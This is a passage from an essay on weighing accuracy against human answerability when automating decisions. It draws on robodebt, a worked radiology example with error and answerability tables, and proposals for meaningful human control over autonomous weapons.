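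The talks have not yet produced a treaty. On 21 November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left open whether it would be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents (Reuters, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). The existing treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

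### What robodebt lacked

Robodebt, the Australian debt calculation scheme that McCoy and colleagues discuss, did badly on both performance and responsibility. It spread the tax office's figure for each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights, but entitlement to benefits depended on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she was earning nothing. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gave 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she appeared to have been overpaid in all 13 fortnights on benefits. She then had to prove that she did not owe the money, perhaps with payslips several years old.

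An officer would have caught this error by looking at the woman's payslips, which would have shown that she stopped work halfway through the year. Before the scheme, officers investigated mismatches by asking people and their employers for such records. An officer who checked only whether the software had divided by 26 correctly would have approved the debt, because the mistake was in the rule itself.

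Checking every case properly would also have been a huge task, since automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. But one person with enough authority could have prevented the wrongful debts before the scheme began. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this kind of averaging might not be lawful, according to the 2023 report of the royal commission that investigated robodebt. Colleen Taylor, an officer who worked on the debts, knew enough to correct the scheme and later told her superiors that it was wrong, but she didn't have the power to change it.

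The government paid for much of the harm before anyone had properly explained it. In 2020 it agreed to refund money it had wrongly collected and settled a class action for 112 million Australian dollars in compensation, without admitting liability. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further 475 million. Taxpayers, who had not designed the scheme, funded these payments.

The government went on using the averaging rule even after senior officials answered questions about the scheme at public Senate hearings in 2017. The royal commission questioned ministers and officials years later, and in 2024 the Public Service Commissioner announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct. There was no responsibility gap, because people with enough power and knowledge had made the decisions. If an officer had signed each debt letter under the averaging rule, the debts would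 have been just as wrong, and only her superiors could have explained why the government was using the rule.

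## How can performance and responsibility be weighed against each other?

An organisation can compare arrangements by the errors each one causes and by how well someone can answer for its decisions. It still has to decide how many more errors it would accept to have someone who can better answer for those decisions. McCoy and colleagues call for a "context-specific balance" between the benefits and drawbacks of human control, but they don't explain how to find it.

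Some cases don't need a procedure for weighing performance against responsibility. McCoy and colleagues mention networking equipment, which makes repetitive, trivial decisions quickly and accurately. Waiting for a person to approve each decision would do more harm than the approval could prevent. The hospital's choice is harder, because a patient cares both whether his diagnosis is right and whether anyone can explain it.

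### Four ways to read the scans

Suppose the hospital can read its 100,000 scans a year in one of four ways. Under full automation, the software files every result and nobody in particular answers for it. Under full review, a radiologist examines every scan and may overrule the software. Under a named owner, the head of radiology sets the software's limits and answers for them, a radiologist reviews a random quarter of the scans, and any patient can ask for a doctor to reread their scan. Under nominal sign-off, a radiologist signs each result after five seconds and changes nothing.

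| Design | Errors a year | Answerability (0 to 1) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 1,000 | 0 | Lowest |
| Full review | 1,390 | 1 | Highest |
| Named owner | 1,100 | 0.7 | In between |
| Nominal sign-off | 1,000 | 0 | Full automation plus about 139 hours of a radiologist's time |

In the earlier example, the radiologist corrected 600 errors but spoiled 990 correct results, which added 390 errors and brought the total to 1,390. Reviewing a quarter of the scans adds about a quarter of those 390 errors, so the named owner's total is about 1,100 if appeals correct as many results as they spoil.

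The answerability scores are invented. Any real score should reflect both whether the right person is responsible and whether anyone can find out who she is, which Veluwenkamp treats as separate questions.

The conflict in this example depends on two assumptions. The first is that all errors are equally harmful. If an uncorrected machine error did more than 1.65 times as much harm as a false override, full review would do the least harm and provide the most answerability, so the two goals would not conflict. The second is that the software cannot identify its doubtful results. If it could, a radiologist who reviewed only those results under her own name would reduce the total to 623 errors and could answer for her decisions. A hospital should look for a design like this before it gives up any accuracy for answerability.

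### Ruling out a design without weighing anything

One design dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Full automation and nominal sign-off have the same errors and the same answerability, so neither dominates on those two measures. Once the hospital counts cost, full automation dominates, because nominal sign-off makes the hospital pay for 139 hours of signing that improves neither measure. The hospital can therefore reject nominal sign-off without deciding how much errors or answerability matter.

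Patients may feel safer when a radiologist has signed the result. If reassurance counts as a benefit, nominal sign-off is better in one respect, and full automation no longer dominates it. But patients feel reassured only because they wrongly believe that the radiologist checked the scan. Nominal sign-off may also make the radiologist a moral crumple zone, a drawback not included in the table.

None of the other three designs dominates another, because full automation causes the fewest errors, full review gives the most answerability, and the named owner falls between them on both.

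### Giving one kind of reason absolute priority

A hospital that cares only about performance will choose full automation, while one that gives responsibility absolute priority will choose full review. The second hospital compares errors only when two designs preserve responsibility equally well. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties.

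Giving responsibility absolute priority can require a large loss of performance. The hospital would have to choose full review, which raises answerability from 0.7 to 1 but causes 290 more errors a year than the named-owner design. It would have to make the same choice even if the named-owner design scored 0.99, or if full review caused 20,000 errors. Absolute priority for performance has the same fault in reverse, since it would rule out the named-owner design even if that design caused only one more error than full automation.

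Giving responsibility priority over performance is more plausible when people object to machines making a certain kind of decision at all. For example, someone may believe that only a human should send another human to prison. But even that person probably wouldn't accept an unlimited number of wrongful convictions to keep machines from sentencing people.

### Setting a minimum

Another rule is to set a minimum for answerability and then choose the design with the fewest errors among those that meet it. With a minimum of 0.6, the hospital chooses the named owner, so someone answers for the software. Gaining the last 0.3 of answerability would add 290 errors.

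The result depends heavily on the minimum. At 0.7 the hospital still chooses the named owner, but at 0.71 it must choose full review. Whoever sets the minimum therefore largely makes the decision. A hospital that already prefers a cheap design has a motive to set the minimum just below that design's score, so it would be better for a regulator or a panel of patients to set it before anyone scores the designs.

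It also helps to state the minimum in words. The panel might require that a named person can explain why the hospital trusted the software with this kind of scan, that she had the power to stop using it, and that a doctor will read the scan again if the patient asks. A hospital would find it harder to adjust these conditions to suit the design it prefers than to lower a numerical minimum from 0.7 to 0.6.

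An organisation can also set a minimum for performance, as Simpson and Müller do in asking that weapons meet a fair standard of risk. If the hospital accepts at most 1,200 errors and requires answerability of at least 0.6, only the design with a named owner passes. If it accepts at most 1,050 errors, none of the four designs passes. The hospital must then find a better design, refuse to use the software, or admit that it will accept something it had called unacceptable.

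### Adding errors and answerability together

The hospital could instead put both on one scale. Let *w* be the number of extra errors a year that it would accept to go from no answerability to full answerability. Each design then has a score:

score = errors − *w* × answerability

The option with the lowest score is best. The named-owner option causes 100 more errors than full automation and adds 0.7 of answerability, so it is better than full automation when 0.7 × *w* is more than 100, or when *w* is above about 143. Full review causes 290 more errors than the named-owner option and adds 0.3 of answerability, so it is better than the named-owner option when *w* is above about 967.

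| *w* | Full automation | Named owner | Full review | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,030 | 1,290 | Full automation |
| 500 | 1,000 | 750 | 890 | Named owner |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 390 | Full review |

A practical advantage of this method is that the hospital doesn't need to know *w* exactly. It should choose the named owner for any value between 143 and 967, so a manager who thinks full answerability is worth 200 errors and one who thinks it is worth 900 can agree on that choice.

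However, the sum makes sense only if the answerability scores measure how much better one design is than another. Suppose they only rank the designs, with full review first, the named owner second and full automation last. The named owner could then score either 0.2 or 0.7, since both numbers give the same ranking. But if *w* is 450, the hospital should choose the named owner at 0.7 and full review at 0.2, so its choice would depend on an arbitrary number. With a score below about 0.26, the named owner would not be the best choice at any value of *w*.

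To give the scores a meaning, the hospital could ask how many extra errors patients would accept for each step. Suppose they would accept 350 to move from full automation to a named owner, and another 150 to move from a named owner to full review. Then *w* is 500, and the named owner's score is 350 ÷ 500, or 0.7. But with these answers, the hospital no longer needs the scores. Moving to a named owner adds 100 errors, fewer than the 350 patients would accept, so the hospital should take that step. Moving on to full review adds another 290, more than the 150 they would accept, so the hospital should stop at a named owner.

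The value of *w* also applies only to one hospital in one year. A clinic that reads 10,000 scans a year, rather than 100,000, should use a tenth of that value or express the trade-off as a risk per patient. If *w* is 500 errors in 100,000 scans, a patient would accept an extra half a percentage point of risk to have someone fully answerable.

### Counting the same benefit twice

People often value responsibility partly because they expect accountable staff to take more care. The number of errors already reflects that benefit, so including it in *w* counts it twice.

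Suppose the radiologist would skim if nobody could hold her to account. She would correct only 200 of the software's 1,000 errors and still spoil 990 correct results, so full review would leave 1,790 errors. Accountability prevents 400 of these, which is why the total is 1,390. Now suppose a manager sets *w* at 1,000 because he values honest answers to patients at 600 errors and the radiologist's extra care at 400. He will choose full review, because its score of 390 is lower than the named owner's 400. But the total of 1,390 already reflects her extra care, so he has counted it twice. If he leaves it out of *w*, *w* is 600 and he should choose the named owner, which scores 680 against 790 for full review.

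He can avoid the mistake by asking whether he would still want someone to answer if the number of errors were the same either way. Any reason that would still lead him to accept extra errors belongs in *w*. Lessons that the hospital learns from explaining its mistakes belong with performance, because they prevent later errors. Trust does too if its value is that more patients come for screening. A hospital that includes compensation in the cost of a design shouldn't also count it as part of answerability.

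### Where could the weight come from?

Economists have measured something that looks like *w*. Suppose a manager would earn 100 on average by letting a colleague make a choice and 90 by making it herself, at the same risk. If she keeps the choice, she gives up 10 for the right to decide. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured this kind of sacrifice in an experiment and found that most participants valued deciding for its own sake.

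Radiologists may want to keep their decisions for reasons unrelated to answering to patients, so a hospital may get the wrong *w* if it asks what they would give up to keep them. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) reports experiments in France and Japan designed to separate three motives for keeping control: independence from other people, power, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries placed a significant value on keeping control, and self-reliance was the only significant motive. A radiologist who wants to rely on herself gains something from full review even if no patient ever asks her a question, but full review would also mean 390 more errors for patients.

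*On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis from Hamburg, reports that the amount people gave up also depended on how much was at stake, how risky the choice was, and whether they stood to gain or lose. A value from a laboratory game is therefore a poor guide to what an answer is worth after a missed cancer.

It would be better to ask the people who may be harmed, or people with no stake in the choice. In *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025), 4,902 people in ten countries compared sets of options as "spectators" instead of choosing for themselves. An overwhelming majority valued freedom itself. The hospital could ask spectators in the same way whether patients should face a 1.1 percent risk of a wrong result instead of 1 percent so that a named person answers for the software. It could then raise the risk in the question until people refused.

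Such answers would need careful reading. Most participants in *Freedom counts* judged how much freedom a set of options gave by the number of options in it. People who took a similar shortcut with answerability might count the doctors who had signed a result, and so rate sign-off highly even when it was nominal. The hospital would therefore have to explain what each doctor could actually do.

People will also disagree about *w*. Suppose a third of patients set it at 100, a third at 500 and a third at 1,000. The named owner would then beat both full automation and full review by two to one in separate votes. The hospital could defend its choice without claiming that everyone shares one value of *w*. Its defence is weaker if the patients who face most of the extra errors voted against accepting them.

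### When no scale can rank the options

Some philosophers would say that the number the hospital is looking for doesn't exist. Kozlovski discusses choices in which the reasons don't show either that one option is better or that the two are equally good. His examples draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who described a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but it would be odd to say that they have exactly the same value.

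Options can sometimes be compared without a unit of measurement. Kozlovski notes that nobody has a unit of justice, but an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas. In the same way, the hospital can tell that full review gives more answerability than nominal sign-off without measuring either. Kozlovski objects to false precision. He imagines an officer who must decide how to respond to a mutiny by soldiers with real grievances. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to give every consideration an exact weight and calculate the best punishment, because several responses may be reasonable and no calculation could show that one is best.

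Ruth Chang, another philosopher whom Kozlovski discusses, argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. Philosophers support this idea with a small-improvement test. Suppose the hospital's board compares full automation with the named owner and cannot say that either is better. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to one would make it the better option. Now suppose the software makes 999 errors instead of 1,000. If the board still cannot say that full automation is better, the two were not equal before the improvement.

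A weighted sum cannot allow for this. If *w* is exactly 1,000 ÷ 7, or about 143, full automation and the named owner have the same score, and one fewer error under either gives that option the higher score. For any other value of *w*, one of them already scores higher.

The test is not conclusive, because the board might hesitate for another reason. There may be a correct value of *w* that the board doesn't know, in which case one design is better and more information could reveal it. Or "better" may be vague, as "bald" is. Kozlovski describes how people who think it is vague can respond, by picking one reasonable, more precise meaning and applying it. For the hospital, that would mean choosing a value of *w* from a reasonable range and admitting that another value would have been just as defensible.

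Chang's own response is that when two options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so give herself a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits herself to music may then have most reason to become a clarinettist. This works less well for a hospital, because it chooses for patients who bear the risk and have made no such commitment. The board can commit the hospital to having a named person answer for its software, but it also owes the patients an explanation.

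That explanation must compare the options. Kozlovski imagines an AI meal planner that chooses a banana instead of a pear "because of its creaminess". This is a reason to choose a banana, but it doesn't explain why creaminess counts for more than the pear's sweetness. He makes the same point about a doctor who must explain why a system recommended one patient for an organ when it could reasonably have chosen another. Similarly, a board that said only that the named owner "improves accountability" would be giving a reason for its choice without comparing it to the alternative. The board should add that full automation would have caused about 100 fewer errors and say why it accepted the extra errors.

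The hospital can allow for parity by using a range of weights. If the board agrees only that *w* lies between 200 and 800, the named owner is the best option at every weight in that range, so the philosophical dispute doesn't affect the choice. If the range is 50 to 500, full automation and the named owner are both defensible, but full review isn't. The board can then choose either of the two, as long as it doesn't present its choice as the result of a calculation.

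### Do some people have special reasons to answer?

Weighing performance against responsibility also raises the question of whose reasons count. Suppose the head of radiology has one free afternoon, when she can either explain a missed tumour to her own patient or help two colleagues explain mistakes to theirs. If the aim is simply to increase answerability, she should help her colleagues. If she has a special duty to her own patient, she may be right to see that patient instead.

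A special duty is an agent-relative reason. Veluwenkamp argues that the difference between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons creates a problem for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control. On his view, an account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system does harm. He says supporters of this account use the tracking condition to help identify that person, the one whose reasons the system follows. But if all reasons are agent-neutral, no reason belongs to the operator any more than to the designer, so tracking cannot identify anyone. He concludes that the account conflicts with the many versions of consequentialism on which everyone has the same reasons.

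Veluwenkamp describes three responses to this problem. Supporters of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would mean rejecting a widespread family of moral theories. They could say that a system should track people's motives, which belong to particular people. But theories of individual responsibility concern the ability to respond to good reasons, so the account would lose the support of those theories. Or they could use the tracing condition instead of tracking to assign responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers this last option, and it suits the hospital. The error count then measures how well the system responds to the facts that matter, and the answerability score indicates whether its actions trace back to someone suitable.

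The dispute about special duties still affects how to combine performance and responsibility. Someone who believes that everyone has the same reasons can use the weighted sum. If she values answerability only for its effects, she should count those effects among the results and set *w* to zero. If she thinks it is good in itself that someone answers for harm, she can make *w* positive. Someone who believes in special duties will find the sum less natural, because enough extra accuracy for other patients can outweigh what the hospital owes to one. She has more reason to set a minimum that every patient can rely on.

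### A default for uncertain cases

The hospital knows how many errors each design causes, but an organisation with a new system may lack reliable figures and need to decide what to do until it has them. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose strong human control as the default, with exceptions that states agree on for particular weapons and uses.

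The proposal distinguishes five levels of control, from strongest to weakest: (1) a human selects the target and starts the attack; (2) a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them; (3) a program selects a target and a human must approve it; (4) a program attacks by itself unless a human vetoes it; and (5) a program does everything without human involvement. Miracchi (2021), in *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control*, quotes an earlier version of the proposal in which the default covers the first two levels, so even a weapon that waits for human approval would need an exception.

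An exception depends on what the weapon does, where and how. A system that only shoots down incoming shells, in a predictable setting, might select its own targets while a person supervises. In a desert or on the high seas, where no civilians are present, a program might select human targets if a person approved each attack. A weapon that circles for hours looking for a target would need more control, because the situation may change during that time.

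Amoroso and Tamburrini require every exception to their default rule to preserve three human roles. A person must prevent disasters when the weapon malfunctions, bear criminal responsibility if an attack is a crime, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. The first role concerns performance, and the other two concern responsibility. Strength in one role cannot make up for weakness in another, so a weapon must meet minimums for both performance and responsibility. The default applies when nobody has shown that it does.

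They base this mainly on moral duties and consider arguments from overall results less relevant. But they add that their rule should also have good results, because it would keep most attacks at a pace people can follow and so reduce the risk of accidental war.

The hospital example shows when a default can also improve performance. Suppose the maker of some new software reports 1,000 errors per 100,000 scans, but the software might make 5,000 on this hospital's older scanners. If a radiologist reviews every scan with the same skill as before, 1,390 errors remain in the first case and 2,950 in the second. Full review therefore adds 390 errors in the first case and prevents 2,050 in the second. If the chance of the second case is above about 16 percent, full review leaves fewer errors on average, which favors it even if the hospital gives answerability no weight.

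Full review should stop being the default once the evidence is good enough. If the software makes 100 errors in a trial of 10,000 scans, its true error rate is probably between 0.8 and 1.2 percent, and caution no longer justifies full review. Each further year of full review would lead to about 390 more errors.

The main weakness of Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule is that states must agree on exceptions by consensus, so one state could block an exception for a defensive system that saves lives. They are strict because they worry that countries that review their own weapons will end up with different standards. The American directive on autonomous weapons contains similar limits, but senior officials can override them. A hospital faces the same choice on a smaller scale. The default may have little effect if the hospital's own managers can grant exceptions, but giving every department a veto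 may mean the default is never lifted.

The default can also work against offensive autonomy in practice. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only find targets by itself, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

Miracchi prefers general criteria to a list of permitted levels of control. She points out that meaningful control cannot require complete information, freedom from error or the ability to call off an attack at every moment, since people lack these with ordinary weapons too. At every level of control, she would ask which kinds of uncertainty are acceptable. A program that only suggests targets may still miss the right ones or make certain mistakes more often, as face recognition has done with race. Her criteria would still apply as technology changed,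 but they give less guidance for decisions today. The hospital could use both approaches by starting with full review and stating in advance how certain it must be about the software's error rate before relaxing that review.

### An order of steps

A decision-maker can combine these rules, using the ones that need the fewest value judgements first.

1. List the designs that the organisation could really use, including the machine alone, and look for one that does well on both counts.
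2. Measure the errors each design causes, weight them by the harm they do, and check who suffers them. Record the cost as well.
3. Describe in words who can answer for each design, what she could have changed and how an affected person would find her. Leave out any benefit that already appears in the results.
4. Remove every design that another one dominates.
5. Have someone without a stake in the outcome set minimums for performance and answerability, and remove the designs that fail them. If none is left, don't use the system until a better design exists.
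6. If several designs remain, ask how many extra errors each gain in answerability is worth, and give a range. Choose the design that wins throughout the range. If there is no such design, choose among those that win somewhere in it, and publish the reason.
7. If the evidence for the second step is too weak, start with strong human control. State what evidence would end it, and who will judge that evidence.
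8. Fix a date to reopen the decision, and reopen it sooner if the software, the cases, the staff or their workload change.

The last step matters even when the system improves. Suppose an update reduces the software's errors from 1,000 to 100, and the radiologist's rates stay the same. Full automation then results in 100 errors, the named owner option in about 335, and full review in 1,039. The gap between the named owner option and full automation grows from 100 errors to 235, so the hospital should prefer a named owner only if *w* is above about 335. A board with a *w* of 250 should therefore switch from a named owner to full automation after the update, although its values have not changed.

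Before giving up answerability, the board should return to the first step. Most of the named owner's answerability comes from the head of radiology and the right to appeal, while the extra errors come from having a radiologist review a quarter of the scans. If the radiologist reviewed 2 percent instead, the design would cause only about 19 more errors than full automation, and the head of radiology would still have 2,000 reviewed scans a year from which to learn how the software fails.

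These steps leave several value judgements to the user, who has to decide how many needless scans are as bad as one missed tumour, and whether fewer errors overall can justify more errors for one group. The user also has to decide what counts as an adequate answer to a patient, how many errors are worth accepting to provide one, and whose opinion should settle the matter. The choice of default is also a value judgement, because it determines whether patients who would benefit from the software or patients it would harm must wait while the evidence comes in.

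Users must also decide which choices to exempt from any trade-off between performance and responsibility. A court may require a judge to decide every prison sentence, which in effect sets the minimum for answerability too high for any automated design to meet. The court can defend that minimum, but it should still estimate how many sentences would be worse as a result, because the people who serve those sentences are entitled to know why the court accepted them.
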